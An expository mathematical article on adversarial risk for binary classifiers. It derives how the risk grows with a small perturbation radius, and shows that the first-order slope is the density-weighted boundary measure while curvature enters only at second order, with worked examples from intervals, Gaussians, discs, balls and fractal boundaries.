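# Expanding adversarial risk in a small perturbation radius, and what the first-order term says about decision boundaries

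## Adversarial risk and the shape of a decision boundary

A binary classifier divides the space of inputs into two regions, one for each class. The surface between them is the decision boundary. A very small change can move an input near this boundary to the other side, which is how adversarial examples arise. Someone can alter an image too slightly for a person to notice and still change the classifier's answer. Adversarial risk is the classifier's error rate when an adversary may change every input by up to a fixed amount.

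When the permitted perturbation is small, the extra errors come only from inputs near the decision boundary. Their number depends on how much boundary there is and how much data lies around it. A first-order expansion approximates the rise in risk as a linear function of perturbation size, with a steeper slope when more of the boundary runs through dense data. The slope has no curvature term, although discussions of robust classifiers often mention curvature alongside it. The boundary's curvature appears in the expression for how the slope changes as the boundary moves.

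### Regions, densities and standard risk

Let A be the set of inputs that the classifier labels 1, with all other inputs labeled 0. Choosing a classifier then means choosing A. The class-0 density is w₀ρ₀, where w₀ is the share of the population with label 0 and ρ₀ is the density of inputs within that class. The class-1 density, w₁ρ₁, is defined the same way. The data density ρ is the sum of the two class densities, and the density gap is g = w₀ρ₀ − w₁ρ₁, which is positive wherever label 0 is more likely.

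Standard risk is the probability that the classifier errs on an input that nobody has touched. It errs on label-0 inputs inside A and on label-1 inputs outside A. With M₀(S) for the integral of w₀ρ₀ over a set S, and M₁(S) for the integral of w₁ρ₁,

R(A) = M₀(A) + M₁(complement of A).

The same number equals w₁ plus the integral of g over A. It is smallest when A contains the points where g is negative and excludes those where g is positive. This choice of A gives the Bayes classifier, which picks the label with the larger class density at each point. If the densities are continuous, g is zero on the classifier's decision boundary.

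As a one-dimensional example, suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an input at x has label 1 with probability x. Then w₁ρ₁(x) = x, w₀ρ₀(x) = 1 − x, and ρ = 1 throughout the interval. The Bayes classifier predicts label 1 when x ≥ 0.5. Errors on each side of 0.5 contribute 0.125 to its standard risk, for a total of 0.25. No classifier has a lower standard risk, because the labels are uncertain even when x is known.

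### What counts as a successful attack

Suppose an adversary who knows the classifier and the true label can move each input by less than ε, the perturbation radius. Adversarial risk, R(A, ε), is the probability that the classifier gives some point the adversary can reach a label other than the input's true label. In the example with ε = 0.1, the classifier correctly labels a label-0 input at 0.45, but the adversary can move it past 0.5.

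In the definition above, "the input's own" refers to the true label of the original point. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions then in use by whether they compare the classifier's answer at the moved point with its answer at the original point, the true label of the original point, or the true label of the moved point. They call the second kind the corrupted-instance definition. They prefer the third, because a small change can sometimes alter the true label, and a changed answer is then not a mistake.

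If predictions are judged by the moved point's true label, a classifier that agrees with the truth everywhere has zero risk at every radius. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the same classifier counts as wrong on every input within ε of its boundary. This definition is reasonable when moves of size ε don't change an input's meaning. The geometric theory depends on it, including recent work such as *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026).

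### The exact split

Take an input with label 0. The adversary can force an error on it exactly when some point of A lies within reach. That happens if the input is in A already, or if it lies in the shell of width ε just outside A. An input with label 1 is lost if it lies outside A already, or in the shell of width ε just inside. Adversarial risk is therefore the class-0 mass of A enlarged by ε, plus the class-1 mass of the complement enlarged by ε, which is the compact form that Morris and colleagues use. Subtract the standard risk and only the shells remain:

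R(A, ε) = R(A) + M₀(outer shell) + M₁(inner shell).

The outer shell consists of the points outside A that are less than ε from A. The inner shell consists of the points in A that are less than ε from its complement. In the example with ε = 0.1, the outer shell runs from 0.4 to 0.5 and has a class-0 mass of 0.055, while the inner shell runs from 0.5 to 0.6 and has a class-1 mass of 0.055. Adversarial risk is 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36.

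Each shell counts only one class because the classifier already misclassifies the other. The outer shell holds a tenth of all the data, 0.055 with label 0 and 0.045 with label 1. The classifier answers 0 outside A, so it already gets the label-1 inputs there wrong. Those errors are included in the 0.25, and moving the inputs adds no error.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) had earlier expressed the same split as natural error plus boundary error, which together make up robust error. Boundary error is the probability that the classifier labels an input correctly but has its decision boundary within ε of that input. The paper's example divides the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε (ten stripes at ε = 0.1) whose true labels alternate between 0 and 1. The Bayes classifier labels every input correctly, so its standard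 risk is 0, but its adversarial risk is 1 because every input is within ε of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always answers 1 has no decision boundary, so its risk is one half with or without the adversary.

The boundary susceptibility is the probability that an input lies within ε of a point that the classifier labels differently, whether or not the classifier labels the input correctly. It equals the total data mass of both shells, which is 0.2 in the first example. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, work with this quantity because, for a fixed classifier and radius, it depends only on the data density. They add a classifier's boundary susceptibility to its excess standard risk. For any classifier, they prove that the adversarial risk exceeds the standard risk of the Bayes classifier by at least half this sum and at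 most the whole sum. The threshold at 0.5 has zero excess standard risk, so the bounds are 0.1 and 0.2. The true increase, 0.11, is close to the lower bound.

### The nonlocal perimeter

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, divided the mass in the shells by their width:

Per(A, ε) = [M₀(outer shell) + M₁(inner shell)] / ε,

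so that R(A, ε) = R(A) + ε · Per(A, ε). They call this quantity a nonlocal perimeter. A mass divided by a width behaves like a length that takes its weight from the density, and the word "nonlocal" records that the data up to a distance ε from the boundary matter, rather than the data on it. Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, likewise speak of a nonlocal notion of length.

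A more formal reason for the name is that nonlocal perimeter shares a property with ordinary perimeter. For any two regions, the perimeters of their union and intersection add up to no more than the perimeters of the regions themselves. Bungert and colleagues use this property to replace the awkward search over regions with a convex problem over functions with values between 0 and 1. The level sets of a solution to the convex problem give solutions to the original one.

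In one respect the analogy with ordinary perimeter fails. A disc and its complement have the same perimeter, but the nonlocal perimeter can change when A and its complement trade places, because the class-0 density weighs one side of the boundary and the class-1 density weighs the other. In the example, the Bayes classifier has Per = 1.1 at ε = 0.1. The perverse classifier that answers 1 below 0.5 and 0 above it has the same boundary point and Per = 0.9. (Its standard risk is 0.75, so nobody would want it.)

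The split is an identity that holds for every ε above zero, every region and every way of measuring distance; a different distance only changes the shape of the shells. It also holds for a finite set of data points, which have no density. Bungert and colleagues consider two equally weighted points, one at −1 with label 0 and one at 1 with label 1. If a classifier assigns label 1 to every input from zero upwards, the shells contain no data until ε reaches 1. Beyond that, both points fall into the shells and the risk jumps from 0 to 1, so the risk need not change smoothly with ε even though the formula is exact. Whether the adversary may move an input by exactly ε, or only by less, matters for some of the proofs and for point data like these, but does not change the risk when the data have a density.

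### Normals, boundary measure and curvature

The shells get thin as ε shrinks, and a few geometric notions describe thin shells well. At each point of a smooth boundary, the unit normal ν is the vector of length one that points straight out of A. Boundary measure is the size of the boundary in one dimension fewer than the inputs have. It is a count of points when inputs are single numbers, length in the plane, and area in space. Integrating the data density over the boundary gives the weighted boundary measure, in which a stretch of boundary where data is dense counts for more than an equally long stretch where there is little or none.

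In the plane, curvature is the angle in radians through which the normal ν turns per unit of distance along the boundary. In d dimensions, it depends on the direction of travel. There are d − 1 mutually perpendicular directions in which the normal tilts only forwards or backwards, and the rates of turning along them are the principal curvatures κ₁, …, κ_{d−1}. Here, the mean curvature H is their sum. Conventions differ, sometimes within one paper. *Adversarial Classification* (García Trillos and Murray, 2020) gives the mean curvature of a sphere of radius r as 1/r in one example, but its general formulas use the sum, which for that sphere is (d − 1)/r.

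Let A be a disc of radius 2 in the plane. Its boundary has length 4π. The normal points away from the centre and turns through 2π over that length, so H = 2π/4π = 1/2. If instead the disc gets label 0 and A is everything around it, the normal points towards the centre and H = −1/2. H is therefore positive when A is a ball. If A is a half-plane, its boundary is a straight line, so the normal never turns and H = 0.

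If each boundary moves outwards by 0.1, the circle's length grows to about 13.19, a rise of 5 per cent, which is 0.1 times H, while any segment of the line keeps its length. Curvature measures the proportional rate at which a boundary's length changes as it moves outwards. It doesn't measure the length itself, since a long straight boundary has no curvature and a tiny circle has a lot.

### Why expand in the radius

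An approximation is useful even though the adversarial risk has an exact formula, because the formula is hard to interpret. It depends on the densities at points away from the boundary, in a way that changes with ε. Where A is narrower than 2ε, the inner shell fills it completely, so the shell's shape no longer reflects the boundary in any simple way. The formula also does not show which region minimizes the risk. At ε = 0 the Bayes classifier gives that region explicitly, but for positive ε, as García Trillos and Murray remark, the problem typically has no explicit solution.

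The slope at zero is much easier to interpret. *An Analytical and Geometric Perspective on Adversarial Robustness* (García Trillos and Jacobs, 2023) describes how both shells shrink onto the boundary as ε tends to 0, while dividing by ε keeps their mass from vanishing. For a smooth boundary and smooth densities, the limit is the weighted boundary measure. In the one-dimensional example, Per(A, ε) is exactly 1 + ε for the Bayes classifier and 1 − ε for the perverse classifier. Both tend to 1, the data density at the single boundary point. The difference between the two sides disappears in the limit, which depends only on where the boundary lies and how dense the data are there.

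The question of shape first arose from experiments. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned image classifiers on adversarial examples and saw their decision boundaries become flatter. They argued that low curvature was a cause of the robustness rather than a by-product. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) supports the observation that the boundaries become flatter, using a newer way of measuring.

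In 2020, García Trillos and Murray studied the problem theoretically, starting from the intuition that a boundary with more surface gives an adversary more places to attack. They began with the Bayes classifier at ε = 0, asked how the optimal boundary must move as the adversary gains a little power, and found that the formula for its velocity includes mean curvature. Their equation suggests that optimal robust boundaries have lower curvature, which they linked to the flatter boundaries reported in 2018, but they had not proved this. By the time the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published *Adversarial Classification* in 2022, they and Bungert had worked out the exact split, which extended the link between adversaries and perimeter from radii near zero to every radius.

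## Deriving the expansion for a smooth boundary

The extra risk at radius ε is the class-0 mass of the outer shell plus the class-1 mass of the inner shell. Both shells lie next to the decision boundary, so we can describe their points by position along the boundary and distance from it. In these coordinates, a Taylor series gives the expansion in powers of ε.

### Foot points and signed distance

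Suppose the boundary of A, written ∂A, is smooth and bounded. Every point y close enough to ∂A has exactly one nearest boundary point x, called its foot point, and the segment from x to y leaves the boundary at a right angle. So

y = x + tν(x),

where ν is the outward unit normal and t is the signed distance, positive outside A and negative inside. The outer shell is the set of points with t between 0 and ε, and the inner shell is the set with t between −ε and 0. However the boundary bends, each of its points carries a straight segment of length ε on either side.

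A point too far from the boundary may not have a single foot point. The centre of a disc, for example, is equally near to every point of the circle, so the coordinates work for the inner shell only while ε is smaller than the disc's radius. In general, ε must be smaller than the smallest radius of curvature, and no two separate stretches of boundary may come within 2ε of each other.

### The volume factor

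When a small patch of boundary with area dS moves along its normals from distance t to t + dt, it sweeps out slightly more or less volume than dS dt. This is because the normals of a curved boundary spread apart on one side and converge on the other.

On a circle of radius r, an arc that spans an angle dθ has length r dθ. At a distance t outside the circle, the matching arc has length (r + t) dθ. The ratio of the two is 1 + t/r, or 1 + tκ, since the curvature κ of the circle is 1/r. In d dimensions the same stretching happens separately along each principal direction: a short step of length s becomes a step of length s(1 + tκᵢ). Steps at right angles stay at right angles, so the factors multiply:

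J(x, t) = (1 + tκ₁)(1 + tκ₂) ⋯ (1 + tκ_{d−1}) = 1 + tH + t²K₂ + …

Here H is the mean curvature (the sum of the κᵢ) and K₂ is the sum of the products κᵢκⱼ over all pairs. In the plane there is only one curvature, so J is exactly 1 + tκ. In three dimensions, J has no terms beyond t², and K₂ is κ₁κ₂, the Gaussian curvature. García Trillos and Murray reach the same product by observing that the principal radii of a surface change linearly with distance from it. They also use the coordinates to reduce most of a proof in many dimensions to a one-dimensional argument along each normal.

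In *Tube formula, Berezinians, and Dwork formula*, Khudaverdian (2007) traces this way of measuring thin shells to Jakob Steiner, who treated polygons and polyhedra in 1840, and to Hermann Weyl, who gave general formulas in 1939. In Steiner's simplest case, a convex polygon of perimeter L grows outwards by t. Its sides keep their lengths, and each corner opens into a circular arc. The arcs together make one full circle of radius t, so the new perimeter is L + 2πt.

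*Robust Smoothed Analysis of a Condition Number for Linear Programming* (2008) describes Weyl's result as an extension of Steiner's and notes that it holds only for small enough radii. At larger radii, integrals of the absolute values of the curvatures still give an upper bound on the volume.

Steiner and Weyl computed volume, but the data in a shell have a density that varies from place to place. Khudaverdian's version also covers this case. To integrate any function over the region near a surface, one evaluates it at x + tν, multiplies by J(x, t), and integrates over x and t.

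### Integrating over the two shells

Applied to the class densities, that rule gives

M₀(outer shell) = ∫_∂A ∫₀^ε w₀ρ₀(x + tν) J(x, t) dt dS,

M₁(inner shell) = ∫_∂A ∫₀^ε w₁ρ₁(x − tν) J(x, −t) dt dS.

In the integral over the inner shell, t measures depth below the boundary, so it appears with a minus sign in the density and in J.

Both integrands now need expanding for small t. Write ∂_ν for the rate of change in the direction of the outward normal. Moving outwards by t changes the class-0 density by about t ∂_ν(w₀ρ₀) and changes the volume factor by about tH. Moving inwards reverses both signs. To first order in t, with every quantity on the right taken at the boundary point x,

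w₀ρ₀(x + tν) J(x, t) ≈ w₀ρ₀ + t [∂_ν(w₀ρ₀) + H w₀ρ₀],

w₁ρ₁(x − tν) J(x, −t) ≈ w₁ρ₁ − t [∂_ν(w₁ρ₁) + H w₁ρ₁].

Integrating from 0 to ε multiplies the constant terms by ε and turns each t into ε²/2. When the shells are added, the constants combine into w₀ρ₀ + w₁ρ₁, which is the data density ρ. The brackets enter with opposite signs, so they combine into the same expression in w₀ρ₀ − w₁ρ₁, the density gap g. The result is

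R(A, ε) = R(A) + ε ∫_∂A ρ dS + (ε²/2) ∫_∂A (∂_ν g + H g) dS + higher terms.

If the densities have continuous second derivatives near the boundary, the higher terms are at most a constant times ε³. Subtracting R(A) and dividing by ε gives an expansion of the nonlocal perimeter whose first two terms are the weighted boundary measure and ε/2 times the integral of ∂_ν g + H g.

### Why the slope contains no curvature

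The coefficient of ε is the weighted boundary measure, which doesn't depend on curvature because J equals 1 at t = 0. Curvature changes a shell's volume only by making the normals spread, and they spread little across a thin shell. The resulting change in volume is proportional to the square of the thickness, so it doesn't affect the first-order term.

### Where curvature enters, and why the gap multiplies it

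Curvature appears at second order, in the product Hg. If A is a disc, the circles just outside the boundary are longer than the boundary, and the circles just inside are shorter. Curvature therefore adds volume to the outer shell, where class 0 adds to the risk, and removes the same amount from the inner shell, where class 1 does. If the two classes are equally dense at the boundary, the gain and the loss cancel.

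The same cancellation occurs in pure geometry. Katsnelson (2008), in *On H. Weyl and J. Steiner Polynomials*, writes the volumes of the shells on the two sides of a closed surface as polynomials in their thickness. The contributions from odd powers of the curvatures have opposite signs on the two sides, so they cancel in the total. Adversarial risk weights one side by class 0 and the other by class 1, so these contributions leave a term proportional to the difference between the classes.

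The second-order coefficient is half the rate at which the integral of g over the boundary changes when every boundary point moves outwards at unit speed. The integral changes because the value of g at each moving point changes at rate ∂_ν g and the boundary stretches at rate H.

García Trillos and Murray do the same calculation with ρ in place of g to see how the weighted boundary measure changes when the boundary moves. For motion at unit speed, they obtain the integral of ∂_ν ρ + Hρ. The term Hρ comes from comparing one boundary with a neighbouring one, and it is nonzero wherever a curved boundary runs through data. It differs from Hg, which appears in the risk of a single fixed boundary as ε grows and can vanish even if that boundary is strongly curved.

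It does vanish on the boundary of the Bayes classifier, where g = 0. What remains is ∂_ν g. The gap is negative inside the Bayes region and positive outside, and its gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which it is zero, so ∂_ν g equals the length of the gradient, |∇g|. For the Bayes classifier, then,

R(A, ε) = R(A) + ε ∫_∂A ρ dS + (ε²/2) ∫_∂A |∇g| dS + higher terms.

On the boundary, |∇g| depends on how quickly the label probability changes. If η(x) is the probability that an input at x has label 1, then g = ρ(1 − 2η), and on the Bayes boundary, where η = 1/2, |∇g| = 2ρ|∇η|. The coefficient of ε² is therefore the integral of ρ|∇η|. When η changes quickly across the boundary, the adversary soon reaches inputs that the classifier almost always labels correctly, and each of these becomes a new error. For inputs uniform on [0, 1] with η(x) = x, both ρ and |∇η| equal 1 at the boundary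 point, so the risk is 0.25 + ε + ε², which agrees with the earlier value at ε = 0.1.

Swapping A with its complement reverses the normal and the sign of every curvature but leaves g unchanged, so the second-order term changes sign and the first-order term stays the same. This sign change is why the nonlocal perimeter depends on orientation, a dependence that Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024) also point out in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*.

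The second-order term also depends on the direction of the boundary. Two flat pieces of boundary through the same point share the same value of ρ there, but ∂_ν g can differ between them because they cross the gradient of g at different angles. Bungert and Stinson (2024), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, mention preliminary calculations in which the next term of the nonlocal perimeter depends on the gap between the class densities and, even when the densities are smooth, on direction. They are considering a more demanding expansion, in which the region may change with ε, but the formula for a fixed boundary also depends on both the density gap and direction.

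### Odd and even powers

The pattern continues to higher orders. Since w₀ρ₀ = (ρ + g)/2 and w₁ρ₁ = (ρ − g)/2, the extra risk is exactly

½ (data mass of both shells) + ½ (integral of g over the outer shell − integral of g over the inner shell).

The boundary susceptibility is the total data mass of the two shells. Because it sums both sides of the boundary with equal weight, its expansion contains only odd powers of ε. The term containing the gap g is a difference between the two sides, so its expansion contains only even powers. The odd-order coefficients therefore depend on the data density, and the even-order coefficients depend on the gap.

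The coefficient of ε³, for example, is one third of the integral of

½ ∂²_ν ρ + H ∂_ν ρ + K₂ρ,

where ∂²_ν is the second derivative along the normal. None of these terms contains g, so curvature can affect the risk of the Bayes classifier from the third order on.

With uniform data in the plane, all three terms are zero, since ρ is constant and a curve has no K₂. If ε is small enough for the coordinates to be valid, the two shells together have an area of exactly 2ε times the length of the boundary. This holds however the curve bends, because bending adds as much area to the outer shell as it removes from the inner one.

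### Two Gaussians and a flat boundary

A flat boundary has no curvature, so only the effect of the densities remains. Suppose the two labels are equally common. Label-0 inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with unit variance in every direction, centred at a distance m to the right of the boundary, and label-1 inputs follow the same distribution centred at a distance m to the left. The classifier predicts 1 to the left of the boundary and 0 to the right, which is the Bayes classifier for these data.

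A label-0 input is lost if it lies left of the boundary or less than ε to the right of it. Its horizontal position is a Gaussian variable with mean m and unit variance, so this has probability Φ(ε − m), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. By symmetry the same holds for label 1, and the exact adversarial risk is

R(A, ε) = Φ(ε − m)

at every radius and in every dimension. With φ for the standard normal density, the Taylor series of Φ around −m gives

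Φ(ε − m) = Φ(−m) + ε φ(m) + ε² m φ(m)/2 + higher terms.

The general formula gives the same coefficients. Each class has half the population and contributes φ(m)/2 to the integral of ρ over the boundary, so the integral is φ(m). From left to right, the class-0 density rises at a rate that integrates to mφ(m)/2 over the boundary, and the class-1 density falls at the same rate, so the integral of ∂_ν g is mφ(m). The coefficient of ε² is half of this, mφ(m)/2. The boundary is unbounded here, but the Gaussian tails keep all the integrals finite.

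For m = 2 the standard risk is 0.0228, and the approximations compare with the exact risk as follows.

| Radius ε | Exact risk | First-order value | Second-order value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0287 | 0.0281 | 0.0287 |
| 0.5 | 0.0668 | 0.0497 | 0.0632 |
| 1 | 0.1587 | 0.0767 | 0.1307 |

At ε = 0.1, the first-order estimate is about 2 per cent too low. At ε = 1, where the adversary can cover half the distance from a class centre to the boundary, it is less than half the true risk. Adding the second-order term removes much of this error, and adding the third-order term, ε³(m² − 1)φ(m)/6, brings the estimate at ε = 1 to 0.1577.

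The second-order term is εm/2 times the first-order term, so the linear approximation becomes inaccurate at a smaller ε when the classes are further apart. With m = 4 and ε = 1, the exact risk is 0.00135, about eight times the first-order value of 0.00017. When the boundary lies in a wide gap between two clusters, the risk has a very small slope at ε = 0 because there is hardly any data on the boundary. The slope is correct, but it measures only the density at the boundary. Most of the errors come from the dense clusters on either side once ε is large enough for the adversary to move their points across.

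### A disc in the plane

García Trillos and Murray devised an example with a curved boundary and a constant data density to isolate the effect of curvature. In its planar version, inputs are uniform on the unit disc centred at the origin, so ρ = 1/π. The class-0 density is |x|/π and the class-1 density is (1 − |x|)/π, so label 0 becomes more likely towards the rim. The classifier assigns label 1 inside radius r and label 0 outside, and the Bayes classifier has r = 1/2. They used the example to find how the best radius changes with ε, but the adversarial risk at any fixed r also has a closed form.

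A thin ring at distance s from the origin, with thickness ds, has area 2πs ds. It holds a class-0 mass of 2s² ds and a class-1 mass of 2s(1 − s) ds. The standard risk is the class-0 mass inside r plus the class-1 mass outside:

R(A) = ∫₀^r 2s² ds + ∫_r^1 2s(1 − s) ds = 1/3 + (4/3)r³ − r².

The adversary adds the class-0 mass between r and r + ε and the class-1 mass between r − ε and r:

∫_r^{r+ε} 2s² ds + ∫_{r−ε}^r 2s(1 − s) ds = 2rε + (4r − 1)ε².

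Each integral also contains a term in ε³, of size 2/3, but their signs are opposite and they cancel. The exact risk is therefore a quadratic in ε,

R(A, ε) = 1/3 + (4/3)r³ − r² + 2rε + (4r − 1)ε²,

valid while ε is no larger than r or 1 − r. The data density drops abruptly to zero at the rim, but that makes no difference until the outer shell reaches it.

The general formula agrees term by term. The circle has length 2πr and the density on it is 1/π, so the weighted boundary measure is 2r. The gap g = (2|x| − 1)/π rises outwards at the constant rate 2/π, and the curvature of the circle is 1/r. Half the integral of ∂_ν g is then 2r and half the integral of Hg is 2r − 1, which add up to 4r − 1.

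| Radius of the region r | Standard risk | Coefficient of ε | Part of the ε² coefficient from ∂_ν g | Part of the ε² coefficient from Hg | Coefficient of ε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.304 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.376 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

At r = 0.2, label 1 is four times as common as label 0 on the boundary, so most of the inputs that the adversary can newly affect have label 1 and lie just inside the circle. A ring of a given width has less area the closer it is to the centre, so curvature slows the growth of the risk, enough to make the whole ε² coefficient negative. At r = 0.8 the proportions are reversed. Most of these inputs have label 0 and lie just outside the circle, where the area of such a ring increases with distance from the centre, so curvature speeds up the growth of the risk.

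At r = 1/2 the curvature is 2, yet its contribution is zero, and the risk is

R(A, ε) = 1/4 + ε + ε².

This is the same polynomial as for the uniform data between 0 and 1, where the boundary is a single point and has no curvature. Both problems have the same standard risk, weighted boundary measure and integral of |∇g|, and these three quantities determine the Bayes classifier's adversarial risk up to second order. At ε = 1/2 the disc polynomial reaches 1, as it should, because an adversary who can move inputs that far can cause an error on practically every input. For larger ε the polynomial exceeds 1 and is no longer a probability.

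### A ball in space

In three dimensions the same example has a curvature term that the plane lacks. Inputs are now uniform on the unit ball, label 0 again has probability |x|, and the Bayes classifier still has r = 1/2. Integrating over spherical layers in place of rings gives

R(A, ε) = 7/32 + (3/4)ε + (3/4)ε² + ε³ + (3/2)ε⁴

for ε up to 1/2. Curvature is again absent from the coefficients of ε and ε². The data density is constant, so the ε³ term comes entirely from the Gaussian curvature: its coefficient is one third of the integral of K₂ρ over the sphere. The two shells together have slightly more volume than 2ε times the sphere's area, because in space the outer side gains more than the inner side loses.

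Even this term depends little on the boundary's shape. The integral of the Gaussian curvature over a closed surface is 2π times its Euler characteristic, as Khudaverdian notes. The Euler characteristic is 2 for a sphere and 0 for the surface of a doughnut, and it doesn't change when the surface bends or stretches. With uniform data in the unit ball, the ε³ coefficient is therefore exactly 1 for any smooth boundary inside the ball that can be deformed into a sphere, even if it is dented or elongated, and 0 for a doughnut-shaped boundary.

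## Checking whether the expansion applies

The derivation assumes a Euclidean adversary, two classes with smooth densities, a smooth boundary and a small ε. Under these conditions, the graph of adversarial risk against ε starts at the standard risk and rises in a nearly straight line whose slope is the weighted boundary measure. Relaxing some of the conditions leaves the slope unchanged. When an essential condition fails, the graph usually has a recognisable defect, such as a jump at ε = 0 or a flat stretch before the rise.

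### Corners, fractals and Minkowski content

Corners don't affect the slope. If A is a square of side L, its outer shell consists of four strips and four quarter-discs, with total area 4Lε + πε². The strips of the inner shell overlap at the corners, so its area is 4Lε − 4ε². Divided by ε, both areas tend to the perimeter 4L. The corners change only the coefficient of ε². Together the shells have area 8Lε − 0.86ε², whereas for a smooth curve of the same length the ε² terms cancel and the total is exactly 8Lε.

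Minkowski content generalizes this kind of measurement. The Minkowski content of a set S is the volume of all points within ε of S, divided by 2ε, in the limit as ε tends to 0. Chambolle, Lisini and Lussardi (2012), in *A Remark on the Anisotropic Outer Minkowski content*, recall that this limit equals ordinary surface area if S is the image of a compact set of one dimension fewer, under a map that stretches distances by at most a constant factor. This condition covers smooth closed surfaces, polyhedra and, within any bounded region, the decision boundary of a network built from piecewise linear units, which consists of finitely many flat pieces. The outer Minkowski content uses only the outer shell and divides by ε. Adversarial risk needs this one-sided version because each shell has its own class density.

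A fractal boundary fails the check. To draw the Koch snowflake, start with an equilateral triangle, replace the middle third of every side with two sides of a smaller triangle, and repeat forever. Each step multiplies the length by 4/3, so the final curve is infinitely long. Its dimension is D = log 4/log 3, about 1.26. Lapidus and Pearse, in *A tube formula for the Koch snowflake curve*, proved that the inner shell has area

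G₁(ε) ε^(2−D) + G₂(ε) ε²,

where G₁ and G₂ return to the same values whenever ε shrinks by a factor of three. *Tube Formulae for Generalized von Koch Fractals through Scaling Functional Equations* (2024) extends such formulas to other curves built in a similar way.

Details much smaller than ε hardly affect the shell, so it resembles the shell of a polygon with sides of about ε. If ε shrinks to a third of its value, the matching polygon becomes 4/3 as long and the shell a third as thick, so the shell's area falls to 4/9 of its value, compared with 1/3 for a boundary of finite length. The extra risk therefore grows like ε to the power 2 − D, where D is the boundary's dimension and the exponent is about 0.74. In d dimensions, the exponent is d − D. The graph of adversarial risk against ε starts at the standard risk with infinite slope. On logarithmic axes, the extra risk follows a line of slope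 0.74, compared with 1 for a regular boundary, and any ripple in the line repeats each time ε changes by a factor of three.

No finite network has a fractal boundary, but a boundary with fine wiggles can behave like one over a range of radii. If the original triangle has sides of length 1 and the construction stops after five steps, the resulting polygon has sides about 0.004 long and a perimeter of about 12.6. The graph is straight only for radii well below 0.004, so a slope fitted at ε = 0.05 would greatly underestimate the perimeter.

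Bungert and colleagues proved that, for a Euclidean adversary of any positive radius, at least one optimal classifier has a boundary that is locally the graph of a differentiable function, even if the Bayes classifier's boundary is irregular.

### Filaments and dense sets of zero volume

When the data have a density, changing a classifier's labels on a set of zero volume doesn't affect standard risk, but it can greatly change adversarial risk. Suppose a classifier in the plane assigns label 1 to a line segment inside its label-0 region. An input has zero probability of falling on the segment, but the adversary can move nearby label-0 inputs onto it from both sides. This increases the slope of adversarial risk at radius zero by twice the integral of the class-0 density along the segment.

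Fryš (2025), in *Existence of Anisotropic Minkowski Content*, quotes a theorem with the same factor of two. Under a condition on how thinly the boundary may spread, the outer Minkowski content equals the perimeter plus twice the size of any boundary pieces around which the region has no volume. The graph is still a straight line, so its shape does not reveal the filament. Finding it requires comparing the slope with the boundary measure of a classifier without such pieces.

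A dense set has a more drastic effect. Return to the uniform inputs between 0 and 1, where an input at x has label 1 with probability x, and to the threshold at 0.5. Now give label 1 to every rational number below 0.5. The standard risk is still 0.25. For any positive ε, however small, every label-0 input below 0.5 has a rational number within reach, and the class-0 mass there is 0.375. The risk becomes

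0.625 + 0.5ε + 0.5ε²

for 0 < ε ≤ 0.5. If the classifier also gives label 0 to the rationals above 0.5, the risk is 1 at every positive radius. The jump at zero is easy to see: as ε shrinks, adversarial risk doesn't return to the standard risk.

The usual repair changes what counts as a successful attack. Against a label-0 input, the adversary succeeds only if the points labeled 1 within reach have positive volume, and similarly for label 1. This definition uses the essential supremum, the largest value of a function when sets of zero volume are ignored. Chambolle and colleagues show that the resulting shell volume is the smallest achievable by relabelling a set of zero volume. The repair therefore amounts to removing the filaments and dust before measuring. In the example, it restores the original risk of 0.25 + ε + ε².

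"Volume" needs care if the data are isolated points. Bungert and colleagues replace it with a reference measure. The data distribution itself is a bad choice for this measure, as their example with one data point at −1 and one at 1 shows. It restricts the adversary to locations with data, so at any radius below 2 the adversary cannot move either point, and a threshold between them has zero risk. Bungert and colleagues instead require the reference measure to cover everything within ε of the data, for instance by adding a Gaussian to the data distribution. They prove that, with such a measure, the repair leaves the lowest achievable adversarial risk unchanged.

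The repair changes the risk of a particular classifier, and a deployed threshold classifier with relabeled rationals would be open to attack. A classifier that compares a continuous score with a threshold cannot have this defect, because the points where the score is at least the threshold form a closed set, and a closed set that is dense in a region contains the whole region. Such a classifier can still have filaments, because a continuous score can touch the threshold along a curve without crossing it.

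### How small the radius must be

The first-order term treats each shell as having a volume of ε times the boundary's area. At distance t from the boundary, the logarithm of the true volume factor J is

tH − (t²/2)(κ₁² + … + κ_{d−1}²) + …

The factor therefore stays close to 1 if both ε|H| and ε² times the sum of the squared curvatures are small. The second condition also keeps each εκᵢ small.

In high dimensions, the sum H can be large even when every curvature is small. For a sphere of radius R, H = (d − 1)/R, so ε must be well below R/d. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, d = 3,072. If ε is a thousandth of R, the volume of the outer shell is then 6.7 times its first-order estimate, and that of the inner shell is 0.31 times its estimate. With equal and constant class densities, the extra risk is 3.5 times the linear value. To keep each shell within about 5 per cent of its linear value,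 ε would have to be below R/30,000. Morris and colleagues meet the same restriction in a proof that cuts a ball of radius r out of a classifier's region. They need εd/r to be small, and for smooth boundaries the constant in their final estimate grows in proportion to d.

Curvatures of opposite sign cancel in H, but their squares do not. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* reports principal curvatures of both signs at every boundary point examined in networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose images are this size. Suppose that half of 3,000 curvatures equal κ, the other half equal −κ, and εκ = 0.03. Then H = 0, yet at distance ε the volume factor is only 0.26 on both sides of the boundary. The paper's "mean curvature" is an average over directions, and H is d − 1 times that average, so an average that looks negligible can still matter.

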